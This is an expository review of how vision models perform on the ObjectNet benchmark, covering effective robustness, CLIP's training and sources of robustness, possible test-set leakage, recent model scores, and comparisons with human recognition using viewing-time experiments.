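Taori and colleagues get the function β by fitting a line to the results of ordinary classifiers. A line fitted to plain percentages would eventually pass 100, so they first convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. They then convert the line's prediction back to a percentage.

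*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar lines for many other pairs of test sets, using more than 3,000 trained models. Changing a model's design, training time or number of training images moved it along the same line. The pattern didn't hold for tissue slides from a new hospital, where models with 95 percent accuracy on slides from the original hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent. Without a clear line there is no baseline to subtract when calculating effective robustness, so anyone who collects a new test set should first plot a few dozen ordinary classifiers to check for one.

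### CLIP against the line

In the one-crop results from Taesiri and colleagues, ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-L/14, the large version of CLIP, are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 75.75 and 75.03 percent. On ObjectNet, ResNet-50 scores 36.18 percent and CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 66.32 percent.

A line through the logits of the five ImageNet-trained networks in the same experiment (AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32) is approximately

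logit β(x) = 1.24 × logit(x) − 2.07.

CLIP's ImageNet accuracy has a logit of 1.10, so the line predicts an ObjectNet logit of 1.24 × 1.10 − 2.07 = −0.71, or 33 percent accuracy. CLIP's actual ObjectNet accuracy is 66 percent, so its effective robustness is about 33 points. ResNet-50 is 2 points above the line and ViT-B/32 is 3 points below it, so CLIP's distance from the line is about ten times the usual scatter.

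Five networks make a rough baseline, and these ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes instead of only the 113 that overlap with ObjectNet, but neither problem could produce a 33-point lead. The labels raise a more serious doubt, because CLIP can choose among any class names the tester writes down. Shown a French press, it can answer "French press", while an ImageNet-trained classifier has to answer "espresso maker". A tester could measure this advantage by making CLIP choose from the same 125 ImageNet labels.

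A change that makes a model worse can also raise its effective robustness. Suppose ResNet-50 answered at random half of the time. Its accuracy would fall to about 38 percent on ImageNet and 18.5 percent on ObjectNet. The line, extended down to 38 percent on ImageNet, predicts only 6 percent on ObjectNet, so the network would have an effective robustness of 12 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much an intervention changes a model's accuracy on the shifted test. Here it is about −18 points.

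### How CLIP learns

CLIP can choose from any list of names because of how it was trained. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, used 400 million pictures from the web and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that each picture's list is similar to its own caption's list and different from those of other captions.

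If s(i, j) is the similarity between picture i and caption j in a batch, training reduces

−ln [ exp(s(i, i) / t) / Σ exp(s(i, j) / t) ],

where the sum runs over all captions j in the batch and t is a scaling factor. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption, so the loss is near zero when the model picks it confidently. A matching term does the same for choosing the right picture for each caption. Researchers call this a contrastive loss.

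*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) describes how the trained model then does zero-shot classification. The tester puts each class name into several templates, such as "a photo of a teapot", and averages the lists of numbers the model produces for that class. The model's answer is the class whose average is most similar to the picture's list. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.29 with "teapot", 0.24 with "kettle" and 0.21 with "watering can", the answer is "teapot".

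### Testing the explanations of CLIP's lead

CLIP and ResNet-50 differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the templates used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

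Earlier results had already made the number of images an unlikely cause. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed a set of pictures with both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. Then they trained one network on the captions using CLIP's method and another on the labels using the standard method. Both fell on roughly the same line. Starting from the original CLIP's text network, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

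The templates and the contrastive loss did not explain effective robustness either. In over a hundred experiments with different templates and class names, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, much as it does when a network sometimes guesses. Networks trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses showed little or no effective robustness.

The remaining possible explanation was the kind of images used for training. Fang and colleagues took about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures from YFCC and trained a network on the pictures alone. They then fine-tuned it on the 11 percent of pictures whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name, using that name as the label. This network scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and an average of 18.8 percent on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent, and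 the two had similar effective robustness. Captions therefore help indirectly, by letting developers use varied pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

YFCC's advantage probably comes from how its pictures were chosen. Flickr can't explain it, because a large share of ImageNet also comes from there. ImageNet's makers searched for class names and kept the pictures that voters confirmed, which favours clear views of one object. YFCC includes pictures that such a search would miss.

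The main weakness of these experiments is their poor classifiers. The best network trained on ImageNet's Flickr captions alone got 31.5 percent on ImageNet and 9.1 percent on ObjectNet, and a difference between two methods would be hard to see at such a low ObjectNet score. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question. But newer evidence from much stronger models also suggests that captions aren't necessary. The model in *DINOv3* (2025) learns from images without captions or labels. With a simple classifier trained on ImageNet added on top, it comes close to the best caption-trained models on ObjectNet and beats its predecessor, DINOv2, by 13 points.

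### Did CLIP just see similar pictures?

Training on varied images may help only because some of those images closely resemble ObjectNet's. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by removing such pictures from the training set and retraining CLIP.

They started with about 200 million captioned web pictures from LAION, a public collection, and added ImageNet's training images. For each ObjectNet photograph, they used another CLIP model to find the most similar ImageNet training image. They then removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the photograph than that ImageNet image was, so the remaining training set had nothing closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet has.

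| Test set | Pictures removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% |

The change on ObjectNet is within the margin of error, so close matches explain almost none of this model's accuracy. They matter more for drawings, but the model still scores far above the roughly 14 percent that ImageNet-trained classifiers of similar accuracy would get there.

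The experiment doesn't rule out a weaker version of the same explanation. After the removal, LAION still had about 1.56 million pictures within a tenth of the similarity limit for ObjectNet, while ImageNet had about 52,000. Having thirty times as many fairly similar pictures could help even if none is a close match. The similarity measure may also give too little weight to an object's orientation, because it relies on CLIP, which learned from captions, and few captions mention that a chair is upside down.

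A follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed a whole type of picture from the training set instead of only the closest matches. It reports that CLIP becomes much worse at recognising drawings and other artistic versions of objects when trained only on natural photographs. Doing the same for ObjectNet would mean removing every web picture of an object in an unusual position. That would be a much better test of whether CLIP can recognise positions it has never seen, but it is hard to decide which positions count as unusual.

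### Scores from 2021 to 2025

The table gives zero-shot accuracies in percent and the size of each model's image-processing network. CLIP's scores come from *SigLIP 2*. The rest come from *Perception Encoder*, by Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), who tested some of the models themselves and copied other results from the original papers.

| Model | Year | Parameters, in billions | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 classes | ObjectNet, 313 classes |
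|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2021 | 0.3 | 75.5 | 69.9 | not given |
| BASIC | 2021 | 2.4 | 85.7 | 82.3 | not given |
| CoCa | 2022 | 1.0 | 86.3 | 82.7 | not given |
| LiT-22B | 2023 | 21.7 | 85.9 | 87.6 | not given |
| InternVL-C | 2023 | 5.5 | 83.2 | 80.6 | 67.2 |
| EVA-CLIP 18B | 2024 | 17.5 | 83.9 | 83.6 | not given |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 2025 | 1.1 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 2025 | 1.9 | 85.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 |

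BASIC and CoCa, both trained on private image collections, had passed 80 percent on ObjectNet by 2022. In the three years since then, ImageNet accuracy hasn't risen, but ObjectNet accuracy has gone up by more than 5 points.

For CLIP ViT-L/14, the table gives 69.9 percent on ObjectNet, while Taesiri and colleagues measured 66.3, so small differences between papers mean little here too. Bolya and colleagues removed the red border, tried both cropping the centre of each picture and squeezing the whole picture into a square, and reported the better result for each model and dataset. This treats models equally but slightly favours all of them, since a user must choose one method in advance.

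High ImageNet accuracy still doesn't guarantee a high ObjectNet score. Apple trained DFN, a CLIP-style model, on web images selected by a filter that had itself been trained partly on ImageNet. The SigLIP 2 paper lists the large version of DFN at 82.2 percent on ImageNet and 74.8 percent on ObjectNet, and a SigLIP 2 model of the same size at 82.5 and 83.0 percent. The two models differ in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if the filter favoured images that look like ImageNet's.

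The models with the best scores may also be too large for a household robot. The smallest SigLIP 2 model gets 74.0 percent on ImageNet and 66.1 percent on ObjectNet, where the largest scores 22 points higher. Enlarging the input images from 224 to 512 pixels on each side raises the ObjectNet accuracy of a model with 86 million parameters from 73.6 to 77.8 percent, but the network then has to process about five times as many patches. Developers therefore need the score of the exact version they plan to install.

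### Training methods matter too

Bolya and colleagues improved a CLIP model step by step, using the same 2.3 billion training images throughout. Their changes raised accuracy from 78.9 to 81.3 percent on ImageNet and from 73.7 to 80.9 percent on ObjectNet. They conclude that better training methods can improve robustness, which seems to contradict the finding that only the training images matter.

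The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because ObjectNet accuracy rises quickly with ImageNet accuracy among models trained on web pictures. Between two sizes of SigLIP 2, for example, ObjectNet accuracy rises from 74.5 to 83.0 percent and ImageNet accuracy from 79.1 to 82.5, or about 2.5 ObjectNet points for each ImageNet point. The changes made by Bolya and colleagues gained 3 ObjectNet points for each ImageNet point, so most of their ObjectNet improvement is what the ImageNet gain would predict.

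Contrary to the pattern, cropping the training pictures heavily at random, varying their brightness and colour, and flipping them left to right added 2.4 points on ObjectNet but only 0.1 on ImageNet. These changes make the training pictures more varied without collecting new ones, so the result arguably supports the view that variety is what counts. They also cost a developer far less than another billion pictures.

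A final round of training on 22 million captioned videos raised the largest model's ObjectNet accuracy from 87.1 to 88.2 percent. This might be because videos often show an object from several sides, but the new captions were also more detailed than ordinary web captions.

### Is the gap really gone?

SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder both score about 3 points higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but this doesn't mean that objects in unusual positions and rooms are easier for them to recognize than those in web photographs, because the two tests use different classes. ImageNet has 1,000, many of them similar animals, while the ObjectNet classes that overlap with ImageNet's are far fewer and more distinct. ImageNet's labels also contain mistakes. The largest SigLIP 2 model scores 85.0 percent with the original labels and 88.5 percent with a revised set for the same pictures.

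If a model got 96 percent on ImageNet's pictures of the overlap classes, with the same names to choose from, its accuracy would drop by 8 points on ObjectNet, about a fifth of the original drop of 40 to 45 points.

Perception Encoder correctly classifies 79.0 percent of ObjectNet's 50,000 photographs when choosing among all 313 classes, so it misclassifies about 10,500. Some of these errors must come from confusing similar classes, such as mugs and drinking cups. ResNet-152 reached only 31 percent on the 313 classes, even after its last layer was fine-tuned on 64 ObjectNet photographs per class. Perception Encoder had no training on labelled ObjectNet photographs.

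For strong models, effective robustness is less informative than error rates on matched classes. The line from the five ImageNet-trained networks, extended to Perception Encoder's ImageNet accuracy, predicts 53 percent on ObjectNet. This puts the model's effective robustness at about 35 points, hardly more than CLIP's 33, although it makes about a third as many errors on ObjectNet as CLIP. Even a perfect ObjectNet score would give it only 47 points. The prediction is also uncertain, because none of the five networks exceeds 76 percent on ImageNet.

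### Whether the test photographs leaked into training

ObjectNet's licence forbids training models on its photographs, but they could still be among the billions of web pictures that the newest models learn from. A high score is good evidence that a model has closed the gap only if the model wasn't trained on those photographs.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched LAION-400M and ImageNet's training set for near-copies of the 18,574 ObjectNet photographs in classes shared with ImageNet. They compared images by the distance between their CLIP embeddings and found no near-copies in either set. The same method found 1,553 of ImageNet-Sketch's 50,889 drawings in LAION-400M, so it can detect copies. The result rules out near-copies in the training data of models trained on LAION-400M, but not in that of SigLIP 2, which was trained on 10 billion images, or Perception Encoder, which was trained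 on 5.4 billion.

Memorizing leaked photographs could fully explain the progress since CLIP only if most of the test set had leaked. Suppose a model would get 66 percent right without leakage but answers every leaked photograph correctly. To reach 88 percent, it would need to have trained on (88 − 66) / (100 − 66), or about 65 percent, of the test photographs. A much smaller leak could still change the order of two leading models. Leaked photographs might also help a model classify other photographs by the same worker, which show the same rooms and sometimes the same objects.

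Developers can fit a model to ObjectNet without training on it, by using ObjectNet scores to choose their training methods. Bolya and colleagues chose theirs partly by the average score on six test sets, including ObjectNet. This is common practice, and the gains probably aren't specific to ObjectNet's photographs, since they appeared on nearly all six sets. But the final ObjectNet score didn't come from an independent test, because earlier ObjectNet scores had helped determine how the model was trained.

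The most convincing check is to take new photographs. Collecting a thousand pictures of the overlap classes with ObjectNet's instructions would cost about 480 dollars at the original rate of 48 cents each, plus the cost of checking them. The margin of error would be 2 to 3 points. Since the new photographs might be harder, as ImageNetV2's were, the tester should also run the original CLIP, whose training data predates ObjectNet. If CLIP fell from 70 to 68 percent on the new pictures and a newer model fell from 88 to 80, harder pictures would explain about 2 of the newer model's 8 lost points, and leakage or tuning would probably explain the other 6.

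### General multimodal models

Many developers now use general models that accept pictures and text and answer in sentences. Most of the evidence on how these models handle unusual pictures comes from tests other than ObjectNet, and it suggests that some of the old weaknesses remain.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on altered pictures from two question-answering tests. On the test that depends more on seeing, making the picture much darker lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 other alterations did at their highest strength, which suggests that the models still rely on things being the right way up. But flipping a picture also inverts any writing in it and can change the answer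 to a question about what is above what, so the result isn't a direct measure of how well the models recognise upside-down objects.

The leading commercial models are stronger, but their scores vary a lot. *AdaLoop* (2026) tests them on 24 visual tasks, such as matching shapes, counting points and completing jigsaws. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.6 percent on the standard version and 80.6 percent on a version with a distribution shift. Gemini 4 Argon falls from 87.6 to 73.0 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3 to 48.7 percent. The models were not trained on either version for the test, so the drops may be partly because the shifted tasks are harder.

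General models can also give different answers when the same question is repeated. A tester who runs one on ObjectNet should therefore show it each photograph several times, shuffling the class names each time, and report both its average accuracy and the share of photographs it gets right every time.

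## Comparing models with people and measuring how hard the images are

The best models of 2025 recognise the objects in 88 percent of ObjectNet's photographs in the overlap classes. To judge how much room for improvement is left, we need to know how many of those photographs show objects that people can recognise. A model can't reasonably be expected to match a wrong label or identify an object in a dark, blurred photograph.

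### The 95 percent figure

Barbu and colleagues give a preliminary estimate of around 95 percent for human accuracy on ObjectNet, based on seven annotators. The images that people consistently got wrong mostly showed an unusual example of the class or an object seen from an angle that hides its shape, such as a pen pointing straight at the camera.

This figure is a weak baseline because the annotators named the objects in a scene, while a classifier gives the whole picture one label. A person who lists both a laptop and the quilt under it has presumably recognised the laptop, but a classifier that answers "quilt" is wrong if the correct label is "laptop". Borji made a similar objection and called for measuring how well people recognise isolated objects. Subtracting 88 from 95 therefore doesn't show that models are 7 points behind people.

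### Wrong labels and unrecognisable objects

While drawing his boxes, Borji found pictures of a tennis racket, a shovel and a tray that are extremely difficult for people to recognize. He also found pictures wrongly labeled as a pillow, a skirt and a tray. He lists classes that are easy to confuse, such as padlocks with combination locks, and bath towels with bed sheets and dishrags. He concludes that many of the pictures are hard even for people, but he didn't count them.

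Wrong labels account for a larger share of errors as models improve. If 3 percent of the labels are wrong, they cause about 4 percent of the errors of a model with 29 percent accuracy, but about a quarter of the errors of one with 88 percent accuracy. Anyone comparing two strong models should therefore have people check the pictures that both get wrong.

### Minimum viewing time

People recognise most objects at a glance but need longer for some. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues used this to measure the difficulty of ImageNet and ObjectNet in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023). They took 50 images from each dataset for each of 50 overlap classes, which they chose to be hard to confuse, and cropped every image to a square around the object. Each trial had four steps:

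1. The participant looks at a cross in the middle of the screen for half a second.
2. The image appears for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds.
3. A scrambled version of the image, called a mask, replaces it for half a second to disrupt any further processing.
4. The participant picks one of 50 class names, without a time limit, and guesses if unsure.

The five short flashes leave no time for the eyes to move to a second point, so people get only one look. The 10-second version shows what they can recognise with plenty of time.

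The study used 2,647 Mechanical Turk workers. Seven people saw each image at each of the six durations, which gave 42 answers per image. The researchers removed 229 images because of wrong labels, bad crops, unrecognisable objects or workers who had seen the same image twice. This left 200,382 answers for 4,771 images. Only 85 of the removed images came from ObjectNet, or 3.4 percent of its sample, so probably less than 3.4 percent of its clearer photographs have wrong labels.

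An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most people name its object correctly. For example, if two of the seven people are right at 17 milliseconds, three at 50 and five at 100, and most are right at the longer durations too, the minimum viewing time is 100 milliseconds. The researchers also used a finer difficulty score, the number of wrong answers out of 42.

Seven answers per duration are enough to compare groups of images but not to say much about a single image. If 60 percent of people could name an object after seeing its image for a given duration, a random group of seven would give mostly wrong answers 29 percent of the time.

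Twelve people repeated the test in a laboratory to check the online results, using 200 of the images, half from each dataset. Their accuracy at 10 seconds was nearly 100 percent, about 10 points higher than online, probably because they were less distracted. At 17 milliseconds, their accuracy was about half the online figure. Recordings with a high-speed camera suggest that slow home monitors show such a short flash for roughly twice as long as intended. The shortest viewing times stated for the online test are therefore too low, but laboratory and online results were similar at the middle durations.

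### Similar difficulty for people, but not for models

People were almost equally accurate on ObjectNet and ImageNet. Mayo and colleagues had reported the same result in *Growing ObjectNet*, based on about 140,000 answers. In a preliminary test of 340 pictures from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, most images were also easy.

Mayo and colleagues estimate that nearly 90 percent of a benchmark score comes from images that people find easy, so the score can hide large differences in accuracy on hard images. Suppose 90 percent of a test set is easy, and a model gets 95 percent of the easy images right but only 30 percent of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 88.5 percent, and doubling its accuracy on the hard images would raise that by just 3 percentage points.

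The next table compares images with minimum viewing times of 17 milliseconds (the easiest) and 10 seconds (the hardest). Accuracies are in percent and drops in percentage points.

| Model | ObjectNet, easiest | Drop from ImageNet | ObjectNet, hardest | Drop from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 28.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 14.1 | 27.0 | 37.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.5 | 8.3 | 30.7 | 42.0 |
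| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 88.9 | 6.7 | 33.6 | 15.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 97.4 | 0.7 | 70.1 | 2.2 |

All five models have a larger accuracy drop on the hardest images than on the easiest. Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 more than halves the drop on the easiest images but increases it on the hardest. The larger CLIP model has a smaller drop on both, which brings it closest to people. Mayo and colleagues found that the other model families they tested improved mainly on easy images as the models grew. The researchers don't know why CLIP differs.

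The increase for ResNet depends on how the drop is measured. On the hardest ImageNet images, ResNet-18 gets 49 percent right and ResNet-152 gets 73 percent, so ResNet-18 has fewer percentage points to lose. As a share of ImageNet accuracy, both lose 58 percent. It is fairer to say that larger ResNets become more accurate on hard ObjectNet images but no more robust, while the larger CLIP model improves in both ways.

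The comparison also favours CLIP somewhat. The researchers fine-tuned every model except CLIP on ImageNet pictures of the 50 classes, which may have made those models rely more on patterns specific to ImageNet. They list ImageNet's validation images among the fine-tuning data, but half of the test images also came from that set. If the models trained on these test images, their ImageNet scores are too high and their drops on ObjectNet too large. But ResNet-18 scored 49 percent on the hardest of these images, which suggests that it hadn't memorised them.

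### What the crops leave out

The researchers cropped every image, so their finding that ObjectNet is no harder for people applies to single objects, not to whole photographs. Cropping removes most of the clutter and the need to find the object, which also helps models.

The way the researchers selected images probably made ObjectNet look easier too. They used all 50 of ImageNet's validation images for each class, but only those ObjectNet images in which the cropped object was "centered and clear", so they might have excluded a photograph in which a hand hides most of a shovel.

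Even so, the models' scores suggest that the ObjectNet sample had somewhat more hard images. CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy drops by 6.3 points across all images, but by less than 4 points in each of the groups that people recognise within 100 milliseconds. Most images are in those groups, so the overall drop would probably be smaller if both datasets had the same mix of easy and hard images.

### What makes an image hard

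Hard images more often have difficult lighting, hidden parts or blur, and easy ones tend to show typical examples of their class. Mayo and colleagues looked for a more exact explanation in ImageNet-X, in which people labeled ImageNet's validation images for 16 properties, such as pose and background. They found no clear pattern. For example, the label for pose applied to 21 percent of the images with a minimum viewing time of 17 milliseconds and 23 percent of those with a minimum of 10 seconds.

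This doesn't rule out that rotation affects people, since few objects in ImageNet are upside down. ObjectNet includes a record of each requested rotation, so a researcher could directly compare viewing times for upright and toppled objects.

Measurements from neural networks only partly explain image difficulty. A ResNet-50 tends to learn hard images late in training, reach its final prediction for them only in its last layers, and misclassify them after very small changes to the pixels. *Growing ObjectNet* describes such measurements as highly accurate predictors of viewing time. But in the later study, all three together assigned only 47.7 percent of images to the correct difficulty group out of three, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Dataset collectors therefore still need people to measure difficulty.

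### Objects in unusual poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested rotation alone. They rendered computer models of 51 objects without backgrounds. Each object appeared upright and in a rotated pose that the network EfficientNet recognised. For 45 of the objects, they also included a rotated pose that the network got wrong, making 147 images in total.

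People and models chose between the correct name and a wrong one that EfficientNet had ranked highly. Of the 24 people, half saw the images flashed for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, and all of them also did the test without a time limit. The table gives accuracy in percent, where chance is 50.

| Who chose the name | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
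| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Average of five vision networks | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

The vision networks did almost perfectly on upright objects, so the artificial look of the images can't explain their errors on rotated ones. A score of 67.1 percent is poor when there are only two names to choose from. Correcting for guessing, with the same formula as for the zoomed crops, gives (0.671 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 34 percent, compared with 98 percent for people without a time limit.

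The choice of images makes the networks look worse than they would on random rotations. EfficientNet had misidentified nearly half of the rotated images, and its wrong answer was used as the alternative name. The other networks averaged 54.2 percent on these images and 80.0 percent on the rotated images that EfficientNet had recognised. EfficientNet fails on 14.5 percent of random poses, so a fairer estimate of the networks' average is 0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2, or about 76 percent. People still do clearly better, as they got nearly all of both kinds right.

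People needed about 2 seconds per image on average to achieve this, possibly because later areas of the brain send signals back to earlier ones. A mask can interrupt these signals. The five networks process each image in a single pass.

At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the networks but made different mistakes. To compare mistakes, Ollikka and colleagues used a measure called error consistency,

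κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement is the share of images on which two viewers are both right or both wrong. Two viewers with 70 percent accuracy would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of images by chance. If they actually agree on 79 percent, κ is 0.21 / 0.42, or 0.5. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's. All five mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people saw the overall shape. People had more trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade.

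Gemini 1.5 Flash's score shows that a model can match people on this test, but not how. Its makers may have trained it on more pictures of rotated objects, or on these same objects, since computer models of them were available online.

### Tests from 2026

*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) used 600 ObjectNet photographs from ten classes. Twenty-five people chose among the ten class names and got 86 percent right after 50 milliseconds and 92 percent after 200. At 200 milliseconds, they did better than all the older convolutional networks, a type that includes ResNet. They did about as well as one of the two vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on pictures and text.

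These scores aren't an upper limit for people, because the test didn't include a longer viewing time. They also provide little evidence about performance on ObjectNet's worst photographs, since the researchers left out blurred and partly hidden objects. In a second experiment, people and models named objects without a list of choices. People did about as well as before, while models without fine-tuning did worse. Both did better when shown only the object.

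Whether a model appears to beat people can depend on how long the people look at a picture and whether they read the question first. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 models the same 960 two-choice questions about pictures. People got 66.9 percent right when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0 percent when they read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted. Thirteen models beat the first score, but only six beat the second. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, got 93.5 percent.

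People could have scored above 81.0 percent if they had been able to zoom in on small details. On one of the benchmarks, people scored at most 60.6 percent, compared with a published human score of 98.95 percent. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 papers that introduce such benchmarks. Fifty-two had no human score, and only one of the others stated a time limit. For ordinary comparisons, Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and giving them unlimited viewing time and the same answer choices as the model. A tester could do this for ObjectNet by showing people whole photographs and the names of all 113 overlap classes.

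Recognising a rotated object is also different from understanding its rotation. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models were 84.2 percent accurate at telling whether an object had turned. When they had to judge the turn against a 90-degree threshold, they got 37.1 percent right, compared with 93.3 percent for people and 33.3 percent for guessing. Commercial models did better but showed the same pattern. A household robot that can name a toppled chair may therefore be unable to work out how far to turn it.

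### Checking a new test set with viewing times

Mayo and colleagues suggest measuring the difficulty of a few hundred images from a new dataset, which they say costs hundreds of dollars. They paid participants about 15,000 dollars for some 210,000 answers, or about 7 cents each. At that rate, 200 images with 42 answers each would cost about 600 dollars.

Their free software runs the experiment on Mechanical Turk, so anyone collecting data now has to adapt it to another service. Kang and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and checked how long the pictures stayed on screen. In 90 percent of online trials, flashes meant to last 80 milliseconds lasted between 80.3 and 85.1 milliseconds, so home computers can be accurate enough at that duration.

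The collector should choose the images at random and measure some ImageNet pictures of the same classes in the same way. If 20 of 200 images are hard, the true share in the dataset is probably between 6 and 14 percent. But 20 images are too few to measure a model's accuracy on hard images, because the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points. A cheaper way to find more hard images is to show each of 1,000 images to seven people for 100 milliseconds, which would cost about 500 dollars. Only the images that most people misidentify would then be tested at the other durations.

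The 10-second answers can also reveal wrong labels. If six of seven people agree on another name for an object labelled as a pillow, such as "bag" or "cushion cover", the label is probably wrong or too narrow. If the six all give different names, the object is probably unrecognisable. The collector should correct the wrong labels but keep the hard images and report accuracy on them separately. Mayo and colleagues warn that quick votes among several annotators tend to remove hard images, and ImageNet's makers used such votes to choose its pictures.

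Viewing times are most useful while the collection is still running. If nearly all of the first few hundred photographs are easy, the collector can ask for dimmer rooms or partly hidden objects before spending the rest of the budget. For a product that has to work in cluttered homes, it makes sense to test whole photographs as well as crops, and to give people enough time to search the scene.
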